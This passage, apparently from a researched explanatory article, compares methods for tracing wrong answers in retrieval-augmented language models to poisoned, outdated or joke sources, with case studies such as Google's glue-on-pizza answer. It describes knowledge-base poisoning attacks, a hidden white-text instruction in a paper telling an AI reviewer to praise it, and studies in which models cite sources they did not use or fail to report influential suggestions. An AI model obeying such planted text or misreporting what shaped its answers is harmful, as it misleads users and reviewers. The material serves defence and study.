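A stand-in model, Llama-3.1-8B by default, computes SC and GC. GC is a single-passage score averaged over the answer's tokens. The three scores have different scales, so RAGOrigin standardises each one by subtracting its mean over the texts covered and dividing by its standard deviation. The responsibility score is the average of the standardised values:

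RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

RAGOrigin sets the cut-off with k-means clustering, which here divides the texts into two groups so that each score lies as close as possible to its group's average. It then flags the group with the higher average. The operator doesn't have to choose a threshold or know how many texts the attacker planted. But the procedure always produces two groups, so it flags at least one text even if every text is genuine.

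Clustering also fails when there are too few genuine texts for comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that scored only the five retrieved texts. On Natural Questions, it missed 48% of the planted texts from one version of PoisonedRAG and 80% of those from the Phantom attack. The published error rates imply that nearly all the texts it scored in these tests were planted, so dividing them into two groups would inevitably label some of them genuine. Searching further down the ranking therefore improves the cut-off and also finds planted texts that the retriever did not return.

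The main tests of RAGOrigin covered nine attacks on five datasets, with 100 wrong answers for each combination. Five of the attacks push a particular false answer and four make the model refuse to answer. RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of the genuine texts and missed fewer than 1% of the planted ones. After the flagged texts were deleted, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. RAGOrigin did about as well with a combined knowledge base of 16.7 million texts, and it missed at most 3% of the planted texts when their number varied from 5 to 50 per question.

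Tracing one wrong answer took 1.3 to 2.2 seconds on a machine with eight A800 processors, compared with about 1.3 seconds to answer a question. Model fees were at most $0.0004. Zhang and colleagues report similar times and fees for RAGForensics.

Zhang and colleagues also ran ContextCite and AttriBoT on the Natural Questions attacks. ContextCite missed 24% to 36% of the planted texts, and AttriBoT missed 33% to 52%. Both also flagged at least 24% of the genuine texts. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to the methods' reliance on a single measure of a text's contribution. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, so redundancy among the five planted texts per question is at least as likely a reason for its errors.

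RAGOrigin's component scores suggest that these attacks are easy to recognise. Embedding similarity alone classified 90% to 100% of the texts correctly on Natural Questions, although it does not use the wrong answer. Planted texts have to resemble the question, and several attacks put the question at the start. Combining the scores still helped, because each score alone flagged up to 10% to 15% of the genuine texts as poisoned for some attacks.

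This resemblance probably also explains how RAGOrigin handles texts that work only together. In one test, an attack needed two planted texts, so the score that considers one passage at a time should have been low for each. RAGOrigin still classified 96% to 100% of the texts correctly, and both planted texts began with the target question, which would have kept their other two scores high.

### RAGCharacter: from a passage to a phrase

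RAGForensics and RAGOrigin flag whole texts. RAGCharacter, which Cui and Liu released in May 2026, narrows the search to a span of characters. It examines only the prompt that produced the wrong answer, so it does not find planted texts elsewhere in the knowledge base.

When the model writes an answer, the system has to log the answer, the retrieved passages, the exact prompt and each passage's position in that prompt. After that, the system only needs to send modified prompts to the model, so the method also works with closed models. The log is valuable because the knowledge base can change before anyone investigates. In tests, RAGOrigin still worked when the knowledge base gained ten relevant texts per question after the wrong answer, but it can't examine a page that someone has since edited or deleted.

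Once the system has a wrong answer to trace, it proceeds as follows:

1. Find the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer, mask the matching words, and run the model again. Stop if the wrong answer disappears.
2. Otherwise, mask up to five passages one at a time and choose the one whose removal weakens the wrong answer most.
3. Mask up to five sentences in that passage one at a time and keep the best two.
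4. Test up to 12 phrases within those sentences.
5. Shorten the best phrase in up to six halving steps, stopping at four characters.

If the wrong answer persists, the program keeps the mask and starts again, for up to three rounds. These limits allow roughly 30 to 35 model calls per round, or about 100 in all, though an easy case needs only one.

Cui and Liu illustrate this with a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. One retrieved passage correctly names Canberra, another says Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a planted note says Sydney is the capital. Masking the word "Sydney" in the second passage may not change the answer. Masking whole passages then identifies the planted note, and smaller masks narrow the result to the false statement.

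RAGCharacter measures whether masking text changes the answer, which is stronger evidence of a cause than a language model's judgment of responsibility. But it has the same weakness as leave-one-out when several passages state the falsehood, and three rounds can mask only three spans.

Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter against five attacks on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, using six language models. They measured how closely the characters it marked matched the planted span. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. Up to 13% of the marked characters on Natural Questions and 23% on MS MARCO lay outside the planted span. Cui and Liu call this a false-positive rate, but it isn't comparable with the rates for RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, which are based on genuine texts that the system flagged.

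These scores are also weak evidence that masking finds the right cause. RAGCharacter reports two spans, one chosen mainly by matching the words of the wrong answer and the other by masking. The published scores are for the matching span. Cui and Liu acknowledge that relying on the answer's words may favour attacks that state the answer outright. An answer the model worked out from several passages, like the 25% rise in revenue, may not appear in any of them.

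The table compares the evidence that each system uses and its main results.

| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin | RAGCharacter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it searches | Knowledge base | Knowledge base | One logged prompt |
| What a language model judges | Whether each text is responsible | Whether two answers match | Nothing |
| What it measures by running a model | Nothing before deletion | Whether a batch reproduces the answer, and how probable each text makes it | Whether the answer survives masking |
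| Main tests | 3 attacks, 3 datasets | 9 attacks, 5 datasets | 5 attacks, 2 datasets |
| False positives | 0.4–2.7% of genuine texts | 0–3% of genuine texts | 0–23% of marked characters |
| Cost per wrong answer | Similar to RAGOrigin | 1.3–2.2 seconds | Up to about 100 model calls |

### Mistakes, outdated pages and jokes

All three systems are designed to find text that an attacker planted. None of the papers tests wrong answers caused by an honest mistake, an outdated page or a joke. The systems' signals can't show intent, because a sincere but outdated statement can raise the probability of a wrong answer as much as a lie does. An operator who treats a flagged text as proof of an attack could therefore search for an attacker when there was none.

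The shop example suggests how RAGOrigin might handle an outdated page. Suppose the search covers ten texts: the outdated page that gives customers 90 days to return a purchase, three current pages that give 30 days, and six pages on other subjects. Assume that all four pages about returns resemble the question equally closely, and that only the outdated page makes "90 days" likely. The standardised scores are then as follows.

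| Text | ES | SC | GC | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | 1.22 | 1.22 | 3.00 | 1.82 |
| Each current page | 1.22 | 1.22 | −0.33 | 0.71 |
| Each unrelated page | −0.82 | −0.82 | −0.33 | −0.66 |

The outdated page has the highest score, but the best division into two groups puts the three current pages with it. RAGOrigin would flag all four, and an operator who deleted them would lose the correct policy. Two of RAGOrigin's three scores measure resemblance to the question, which helps when planted texts resemble the question more closely than genuine ones do, but an outdated page resembles it no more closely than its replacement does.

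RAGForensics should do better here, since only the outdated page supports "90 days". It would probably also flag the Reddit joke behind Google's advice to put glue on pizza, because its judge doesn't check whether a text is true. RAGCharacter could find the phrase "90 days" in the outdated page, which would help the operator correct the page instead of deleting it.

RAGForensics has more difficulty with a passage that the model misreads. In the Obama example, the cited chapter did not claim that Obama was a Muslim, so a careful judge should not label it as poisoned, even if it caused the answer. RAGCharacter might identify the words that misled the model, but the operator would be wrong to delete them as poison.

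Both knowledge-base papers propose ways to recognise errors that no attacker caused. With RAGForensics, the operator deletes the flagged texts and asks the question again. If the same wrong answer returns, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the error did not come from an attack. They give no figures for how well this works. The wrong answer could also return because the judge missed some planted texts, as it often did with the refusal attacks. And if deleting an outdated page corrects the answer, the operator can't tell from this rule whether the page was merely outdated or planted by an attacker.

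For RAGOrigin, Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model the question without any retrieved text. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the model rather than the knowledge base. They tested this check on 100 wrong answers per dataset from unattacked systems, and it classified 97% of them correctly.

This is the closest any of the three papers comes to testing innocent errors, but it covers mainly one kind. An error passes the check only if the model also makes it without the documents, so the model could make at least 97% of these errors from memory. If an outdated page misleads a model that would otherwise answer correctly, the error fails the check, and the operator would treat the page as a suspected attack. The remaining 3% may include such cases, but Zhang and colleagues do not describe them.

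The check should come before the search for poisoned entries. If the model gives the wrong answer whatever documents it is given, every batch will reproduce that answer and RAGOrigin's search won't meet its stopping condition.

The systems also depend on honest reports, since someone could report a correct answer as wrong to get the documents behind it deleted. RAGForensics has its judge ignore whether the answer is correct, and RAGOrigin always flags at least one text, so neither would detect a false report. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person check the flagged texts before the operator removes anything. The reviewer could also recognise an outdated page or a joke.

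## Answers from the model's memory, and citations that do not show what was used

A passage can match a false answer that the model would have given from memory anyway, so the RAGOrigin paper proposes repeating the question with no retrieved text. Memory complicates every method based on ablation, because removing passages from the context doesn't remove what the model already knows.

### The no-context check

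The simplest test is to compute p(R | ∅, Q), the answer's probability when the model receives only the question. It takes one short forward pass. The table gives illustrative figures for three versions of the shop example, with "90 days" as the false answer.

| Situation | Full context | Without the outdated page | No context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum post repeats the figure | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
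| The model learned the figure in training | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The model learned the figure, but a current page gives 30 days | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

In the top two rows, removing the outdated page barely changes the probability of "90 days", so the page's leave-one-out score is near zero. The investigator can tell these cases apart by the answer's probability without any context. If it is 0.02, the answer depended on the context, and the investigator should look for another copy of the false claim. If it is 0.90, the model could have produced the answer by itself, and deleting documents would not stop it.

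The bottom row shows how the check can mislead. The model would probably answer "90 days" without any documents, so the check attributes the answer to memory. But the current page alone cuts the probability of that false answer to 0.10, and adding the outdated page raises it again. Deleting the outdated page would therefore nearly eliminate the false answer. An investigator needs to measure the effect of removing the page as well as the no-context probability.

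A high no-context probability also doesn't show how the model produced the answer on this occasion. The model could have answered from memory, but it may still have copied the answer from the passage. The probability depends on wording too, as in any ablation. If a model would write "three months" from memory, "90 days" has a low no-context probability even though the model had already learned the claim.

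### Attribution scores before and after a model learns the facts

In a July 2026 study, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, researchers at Aalto University tested whether attribution scores can separate context from memory. They controlled what the models knew by fine-tuning them (training them further) on one collection of cybersecurity documents and holding back another. When the models answered multiple-choice cybersecurity questions without context, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

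The researchers compared ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TokenShapley scores passages by comparing the model's internal vectors for the answer's tokens with those for the context's tokens. The researchers computed the usual measures on ordinary question sets and news summaries, and ContextCite was best at predicting the effects of random ablations. Its linear datamodeling score was the highest on all five datasets, ranging from 0.83 to 0.97 for the two 8-billion-parameter models.

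AttriBoT usually found the single passage whose removal lowered the answer's probability most. For Qwen3-8B, removing AttriBoT's top passage lowered the answer's log-probability 1.6 to 2.0 times as much as removing ContextCite's, across the three main datasets. For LLaMA3-8B, ContextCite did best on those datasets. No method can do better than exact leave-one-out on this measure, so AttriBoT's approximations or some detail of the set-up must explain ContextCite's better result.

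To test memory against context, the researchers built a set of 1,987 cybersecurity questions with six passages each, three from the documents used in fine-tuning and three from the held-back ones. An embedding search found candidates related to the question and its correct answer, and GPT-4o picked the most relevant. GPT-4o then joined the six passages into a single document, keeping track of where each part came from. Passages from the fine-tuning documents were labeled "memory", and the rest "context".

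The methods produce scores, so the researchers added rules to convert them to labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counted as "context" if it received at least a sixth of the total positive score, an equal share among six passages. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the threshold rose with the model's ability to give the answer without any context. Both rules assume that removing a passage has little effect if the model has already learned its contents.

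No method did meaningfully better than guessing. The highest share of correct labels was 52%, for TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B, and the results for Qwen3-32B were also near 50%. Other thresholds would not have helped, because the AUC was about 0.5 for every method on both of the smaller models. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen passage of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen passage of the other.

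The safer conclusion from this result is that a passage's attribution score does not reveal whether the model has seen its contents before. The result does not prove that scores can't tell whether an answer came from memory, because the labels record which collection a passage came from, not what the model used. A model can read an answer from a passage it saw in training, or ignore a passage that is new to it. The share of correct labels also covers only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly with no context and the original model got wrong. Since the fine-tuned model could answer all of these from memory, removing a new passage might change the answer as little as removing a familiar one, and even a perfect contributive method could score both near zero.

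The rankings also changed when the models learned the material through fine-tuning. Each method's rankings before and after were compared using a measure that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 when the rankings are identical, and the results were between 0.34 and 0.56. TracLLM was usually the best at picking passages that the original models needed to answer correctly, but its rankings were among the least stable. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's hardly changed.

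The researchers treat the changes as a fault because a passage can support an answer whether or not the model learned the same information in training. That standard is closer to corroborative attribution, whereas a contributive score should fall when the model can answer without the passage. Their practical warning still holds, because a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its contents.

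### Reading the source from internal activity

Memory and context can lead to exactly the same text, so some researchers look for a difference inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as its input. To train one, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, needed examples in which they knew the source of each answer. They built a dataset called AttriWiki from Wikipedia passages as follows:

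1. GPT-4o-mini picks a name from the passage, such as a person or a place.
2. The program uses three prompts to test whether the model can produce the name without the passage.
3. If the model can, GPT-4o-mini removes the name from the passage, so the model has to recall it. If not, the name stays, so the model has to read it.
4. GPT-4o-mini adds an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, and the model completes it.
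5. The program saves the model's internal vectors as it writes, labelled "memory" or "context".

This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. A simple probe that combined all the layers had an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer, and the best probe reached 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording alone is enough to predict some of the labels but not most of them.

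The simple probe was also 92% to more than 99% accurate on two other question sets. One set came with passages containing the answers and the other had no passages, so a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would also have done well. Brink and colleagues ruled out that shortcut by pairing facts the model knew with unrelated passages. The probe still classified 92% of those answers as coming from memory.

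A probe could also learn to detect whether the answer appears in the passage. This shortcut is harder to rule out, because in AttriWiki the answer always appears when the label is "context" and never when it is "memory". When the researchers used unrelated passages that happened to contain the answer's words, the simple probe's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex probe's fell to 0.54, close to chance.

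When the model knew the answer and the passage also gave it, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context. If that is right, models usually take the answer from the passage even when they could have recalled it, and an investigator who relied on the no-context check would wrongly attribute most of these answers to memory. But these cases have no independent labels to check the probe against, and a probe that partly detects whether the answer is in the passage would also tend to attribute these answers to the context.

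The probes also worked when a false statement in the context contradicted the model's memory, which is closer to a bad document misleading a model. Their F1 scores were 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe designed for such conflicts. In a separate test, errors rose by up to about 70% when the model relied on a misleading passage instead of its memory, and by about 30% when it relied on memory instead of a useful passage.

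When the no-context probability is high, a probe could help an investigator tell whether the model still took the answer from the retrieved documents. But it can't identify which passage the answer came from, and it needs access to the model's internal vectors and must be retrained for each model. Brink and colleagues report that it works less well for answers that don't centre on a specific name.

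Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compare a model's internal vectors with and without the retrieved passage. They call the method Computational Reality Monitoring, after the psychological term for telling real perceptions from imagined ones. For each layer ℓ that they use, they compute

shift(ℓ) = (h with passage − h without passage) · v

where h is the layer's vector at the last token and v is the direction in which these differences vary most. A classifier then uses the shifts to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data. Across nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95. Methods that looked only at how probable the model found the passage's text scored 0.55 to 0.60.

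Yu and colleagues state that the method does not certify which source the model used for a particular answer. A model can recall only passages it has seen, but it may have seen a passage without recalling it for that answer. The July study's labels have the same limitation. The two studies used different data, but together they suggest that a model's internal vectors may carry traces of training exposure that attribution scores miss.

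The classifier may partly be separating older subjects from newer ones, rather than text the model trained on from text it did not. The passages labelled as seen came from Wikipedia before March 2017, and those labelled as unseen came from after February 2018. Llama 3.1's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, so it had probably trained on many of the "unseen" articles. Matching the two groups by topic changed the AUC by less than 0.06, but that would not remove a difference in age. The method also failed on MIMIR, a benchmark whose two groups come from the same collection of Wikipedia text. Yu and colleagues attribute that failure to the benchmark's mixing of domains, but reliance on age could also explain it.

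### Citations added after the fact

Users of deployed systems see the citations that a model writes beside its claims, but seldom see attribution scores or internal vectors. These citations may not show where the claims came from, though it is natural to assume that they do. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as *faithful* if the document was in the context, supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it. When a model instead answers from memory and then cites a document that agrees, the paper calls this *post-rationalization*.

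The often-repeated figure that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful comes from their paper. They tested one model, Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. They prompted it to write its answer without citations and then again with them. After it had answered questions from Natural Questions, the researchers took short phrases, typically two to four tokens long, that it had supported with a citation, and pasted each one onto the end of a different document. A document that merely ends with the words "Emperor penguin" is no evidence about the largest penguin, so the model should not cite it for that claim.

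The model repeated its original statement in 63% to 70% of the new answers, and the researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document. It did so in 12% of cases when they had picked the document at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The 57% is therefore the rate at which a planted phrase led to a citation under the most favourable condition. The experiment did not measure what share of ordinary citations a model adds after the fact, and it does not show that the answers came from memory. The document that originally supported the statement was apparently still in the context in most cases, so the model could have used it and then added an extra citation. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that inserting text may change how the model produces its answer. The experiment does show that matching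 words on a relevant-looking page are often enough for a model to cite it.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked short factual questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that stated the answer and once with an unrelated one. At the point where the model had written the answer, they measured whether it preferred to open a citation bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, to see which values changed that preference.

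One important location was the word "Uganda" in the question. Copying the model's internal values for that word from one run to the other could switch the citation on or off, even though the question was identical in both. These values apparently recorded that the word also appeared in the document. Parts of the middle layers then passed this signal on. Disrupting just one attention head there removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, although no single head could restore much of it.

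The internal values at the answer were not among the strongest influences on the citation, though one would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names between the question and the document, and may run separately from the process that produces the answer. They could also restore more than 90% of missing citations, with little effect on the answers, by making the parts they had identified 20% stronger.

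The design may exaggerate the role of names. The relevant document mentioned Uganda and the unrelated one usually would not have, so matching the name was a good way to tell them apart. A document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test. The study also tested only one small model, mostly with single-sentence documents, and did not trace how the model produced its answers. Still, the finding gives an investigator a specific reason to doubt a citation, which may show only that the document and the question share a subject.

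### Training a model to report what changed its answer

One can also ask a model directly what its answer depended on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this in October 2026 on eleven frontier models, using 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They prompted the model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none".

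To test whether a suggestion mattered, they asked the same question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present and at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, or had not adopted it when the suggestion was present. The table gives results for some of the models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model named and the share of non-influential ones that it left out. A model that always names the suggestion, or never does, scores 0.50.

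| Model | Named when influential | Named when not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

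Nine of the eleven frontier models each named only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini named most of the suggestions that influenced its answers, but it credited suggestions that had made no difference almost as often. These models seldom followed a wrong suggestion, so the rates are based on 126 to 396 influential cases per model.

This test used suggestions from a user, and the results may not carry over to retrieved passages, because the same model can behave differently with another kind of information. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8% of influential suggestions, but 92% of influential answer keys placed in its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Qwen3-8B makes the opposite mistake with passages, often crediting ones that did not change its answer. On 200 science questions with passages that argued for a wrong answer, it credited the passage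 65% of the time when the passage had not changed its answer, and 98% of the time when it had.

Zhou and colleagues developed a training method called CREDIT to correct both mistakes. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question that comes with a piece of information and writes its final line about what it relied on.
2. The program repeats the question without the information to find out whether it was influential.
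3. The program rewrites only the final line to match that result, leaving the model's reasoning and answer as they were.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the corrected responses.

They trained four open models on user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI. In their main test, on user suggestions, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training on randomly shuffled labels left it at 0.50, so the improvement did not come from learning the format. Teaching Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence in its reasoning did not carry over to the final answer, which is the part users see. It scored 0.74 in the reasoning and 0.50 in the answer.

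Three trained versions of Qwen3-8B also did better on the science passages, which were not part of their training. They credited 86% to 92% of the influential passages and 21% to 38% of the others, which raised balanced accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Training on user suggestions alone made the model's reports about passages worse, so operators who want reliable reports about retrieved text have to include such text in the training.

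The trained Qwen3-8B still got about one report in six wrong. In one case, a user wrongly suggested that Patrick Duffy had played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*. The model answered "J.R. Ewing" and reported relying on nothing, although it correctly answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times without the suggestion. The model also made the opposite mistake of crediting information without good reason. In 48 of 50 such reports, it would have given the same answer from memory, but it ended each report by stating that it would not have given the answer without that information.

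Repeating the question is more reliable than a trained report, and Zhou and colleagues treat it as the reference standard. A single extra answer without the suggestion matched their labels, which were based on four answers, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That figure is slightly optimistic because the single answer was one of the four. Repeating the question is the better choice for an investigator who can rerun the system, while a trained report is more useful to someone who sees only one response and can't test it.

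CREDIT also has the limits of the test that produces its labels. With one piece of information, that test is a form of the no-context check, and Zhou and colleagues note that "non-influential" does not rule out internal reliance on the information. With several pieces, the program removes one piece at a time, so it misses redundant passages just as leave-one-out does. If either of two passages was enough to produce the false answer, a model that had learned the rule perfectly would report relying on nothing, even if it could not have given the answer without the context.

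## Reconstructing failures in deployed systems

In most of the tests described so far, researchers could rerun the system that gave the false answer. When a commercial product fails in public, an outside investigator often has only a screenshot and a few links. The company that runs the product can do better only if it kept the right records. Either way, the investigator has to rebuild the original run and apply attribution to the copy.

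### The glue answer and its source

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews answered a search for "cheese not sticking to pizza" by suggesting "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" for the sauce. The answer spread on X, including in a May 22 post that Digital Trends reproduces. A day later, Fortune (2024) named the apparent source, an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. According to Futurism's *In Deep Dish*, internet users had identified it.

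The Reddit comment recommends mixing "about 1/8 cup of Elmer's glue" into the sauce for "a little extra tackiness", and adds that any glue will do if it is non-toxic. Google's answer had the same quantity, reason and condition. The match makes it very likely that the answer derives from the comment, but it doesn't establish that the model drew on the search results, because a public comment that old could also have been in its training data.

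Google's blog post *AI Overviews* (2024) supports the second explanation. It lists the glue advice among summaries that featured sarcastic content from discussion forums, though it does not name the comment or the other pages the model received. The evidence is clearer for the query "How many rocks should I eat?", which the post also describes. Almost nobody had searched for it before the answer went viral, and few websites discussed the question seriously. One of the few relevant pages was satire republished by a geological software company, and the AI Overview linked to it. Because there were so few other relevant pages, the link is fairly good evidence that the satire caused the answer.

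Google also warned that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. An investigator who starts from a screenshot should therefore confirm that the system gave that answer.

Google's fixes included limiting satire and user-generated content and restricting which searches trigger a summary, but the glue advice came back. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) described it as persistent in mid-June, and 9to5Google later found AI Overviews drawing the advice from news articles about the original mistake. Deleting the joke would not have removed these new sources. By then, anyone who repeated the search was also testing a different context from the one behind the first answer.

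### Rebuilding the glue answer with TracLLM

Wang and colleagues used the glue answer as a case study. They downloaded 303 comments from the Reddit thread and treated each as a passage. They then ran TracLLM, which searches groups of passages for those that make an answer more probable, and used Llama-3.1-8B to compute the probabilities. When they asked for the one comment most responsible for Google's answer, TracLLM returned the joke.

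This shows that the joke stands out from the rest of the thread when a different model scores Google's words, but not what happened inside Google's system. That system used a customised Gemini model with its own prompt, and its retriever may have supplied only part of the thread, along with pages from other sites. If Google's model had copied the advice from another page that repeated the joke, TracLLM would still have picked the Reddit comment, because the other page was not among the candidates.

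People had also already done much of the tracing by finding the right thread on the web. A text search of the thread for "1/8 cup" would probably have found the comment. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with a simpler method, so the case demonstrates a use of TracLLM but provides little evidence of its accuracy.

### A hidden instruction in a research paper

Academic reviewers increasingly have access to language models, and some authors have tried to exploit this. *AttnTrace* cites an investigation by the news organisation Nikkei, which found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers, using white or tiny text that a person would miss but a model would read. Such instructions are a potential concern for the organisers of the AAAI-26 artificial intelligence conference, who used a language model to review every submission.

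The AttnTrace paper examines another paper, found online, with a hidden instruction telling the model to give a positive review and highlight no negatives. A tool that also extracts invisible words converted the PDF to text. GPT-4o-mini, asked to review the text for a leading conference, strongly recommended acceptance. The 18,350-word text was then divided into 100-word passages and scored with AttnTrace, which measures how much attention a model gives each passage as it processes the answer. Llama-3.1-8B supplied the attention weights because GPT-4o-mini's are not available. The scoring took 36 seconds, and the top-scoring passage contained the hidden instruction.

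The investigators produced the review themselves, so they had nearly everything they needed except GPT-4o-mini's weights. But they do not report what GPT-4o-mini wrote without the hidden instruction, and the paper might have earned a recommendation anyway. Generating several reviews with and without the instruction would show how much it changed the verdict.

It would also help to score the sentence recommending acceptance separately from the rest of the review. Much of any review summarizes the paper's genuine content, so a score for the whole review mixes the causes of that summary with the causes of the recommendation.

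### Using one model to explain another's answer

Both reconstructions used Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in for a closed model. AttnTrace tested this approach more widely, with three planted passages per question and five deletions. The table shows the results, comparing Llama's own answers with those of six closed models.

| Model that wrote the answer | Instructions: recall | Instructions: false answers, before and after removal | False texts: recall | False texts: false answers, before and after removal |
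|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 77%, 1% | 0.97 | 48%, 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 82%, 1% | 0.99 | 70%, 4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 63%, 0% | 0.99 | 47%, 5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.92 | 60%, 0% | 0.97 | 42%, 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | 51%, 0% | 0.99 | 76%, 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.87 | 38%, 3% | 1.00 | 73%, 9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.88 | 59%, 3% | 0.93 | 42%, 6% |

Llama traced GPT-5's answers about as well as its own. But planted passages contain the false answer or an instruction to give it, so almost any capable model would connect them with the answer.

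A subtle error may be specific to the original model. In the Obama example, Google's system apparently misread a chapter that mentioned a false theory. A stand-in that reads the chapter correctly may assign the false answer a low probability whichever passages it receives, so its ranking of the passages would depend on small differences that have little to do with the error. Running the stand-in without any context also shows only what the stand-in learned in training, which may differ from what the original model learned.

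The investigator can test the stand-in by having it write its own answer from the reconstructed context. If it makes the same mistake as the original model, its scores at least describe a mistake the two models share. The investigator should trust the scores less if the stand-in answers correctly.

### Causes that are harder to spot

Wang and colleagues also tried a harder version of their planted-instruction test, in which the false answers were close to the correct ones. For ten questions, they changed a single word of the correct answer, such as "Ryan O'Neal" to "Ryan O'Navil", whereas the usual false answers can differ greatly from the correct ones. Every passage that TracLLM returned was a planted one, and its recall was 0.69, compared with 0.77 in the usual version. However, only the answers were subtle, because the passages still contained explicit instructions to give them.

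In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) test attribution on questions that mostly lack such conspicuous causes. They collected records of AI agents doing tasks such as customer service and wrote 1,396 questions about why an agent took a particular action. For example, if an agent cancelled a flight reservation, the questions might be which policy allowed it and where the reservation number came from. Each question has one earlier step labelled as the source. The main test used 1,041 questions about agents powered by GPT-4.1, with three open models of 2 to 3 billion parameters as stand-ins for GPT-4.1.

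Leave-one-out and ContextCite ranked the labelled source first for 32% to 45% of the questions and in the top five for 56% to 68%. The histories averaged about 40 steps, so these results are much better than chance, but they are far below those for planted passages.

The two kinds of test are not directly comparable, because these labels mark where information first appeared in the visible record. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues distinguish this from what caused the model's decision internally. If a user gives a reservation number in the first message and later messages repeat it, removing the first message would change little. Leave-one-out could then correctly give that message a low score and still be marked wrong. Leave-one-out and ContextCite also score the whole action, whereas each question concerns one aspect of it.

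The researchers' own method addresses the second problem by comparing the action with an alternative that lacks the aspect in question, such as proceeding without that reservation number. It computes how sensitive the stand-in's choice between the two is to each token in the history, then gives more weight to tokens related to the question:

w = a × exp(r / τ)

Here a is the size of the token's gradient, r is the similarity between its embedding and the question's, and τ controls how strongly relevance counts. The method then combines the token scores for each step. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, while ContextCite needed 64 forward passes in this test.

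With a single stand-in, it ranked the source first for 38% to 57% of questions and in the top five for 81% to 87%. On one of the three models, leave-one-out was better at picking the top source. The full system combines all three stand-ins and asks another language model to choose when they disagree. It found the source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model that read the whole record. An investigator can't directly check which stand-in best resembles the closed model, so disagreement between them is a useful warning.

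### False search answers in 2026

False search summaries can have serious consequences. According to the FBI, an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he was an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly defrauded dozens of women of $1.3 million (Harrison Dupré, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, 2026). In June, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, 2026).

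ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) describes a case in which journalists identified the likely source. While investigating a Texas businessman, they found the website of one of his companies, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. According to the site, the company had more than 850 employees and oil storage at six locations around the world, which did not fit anything the journalists had learned about him.

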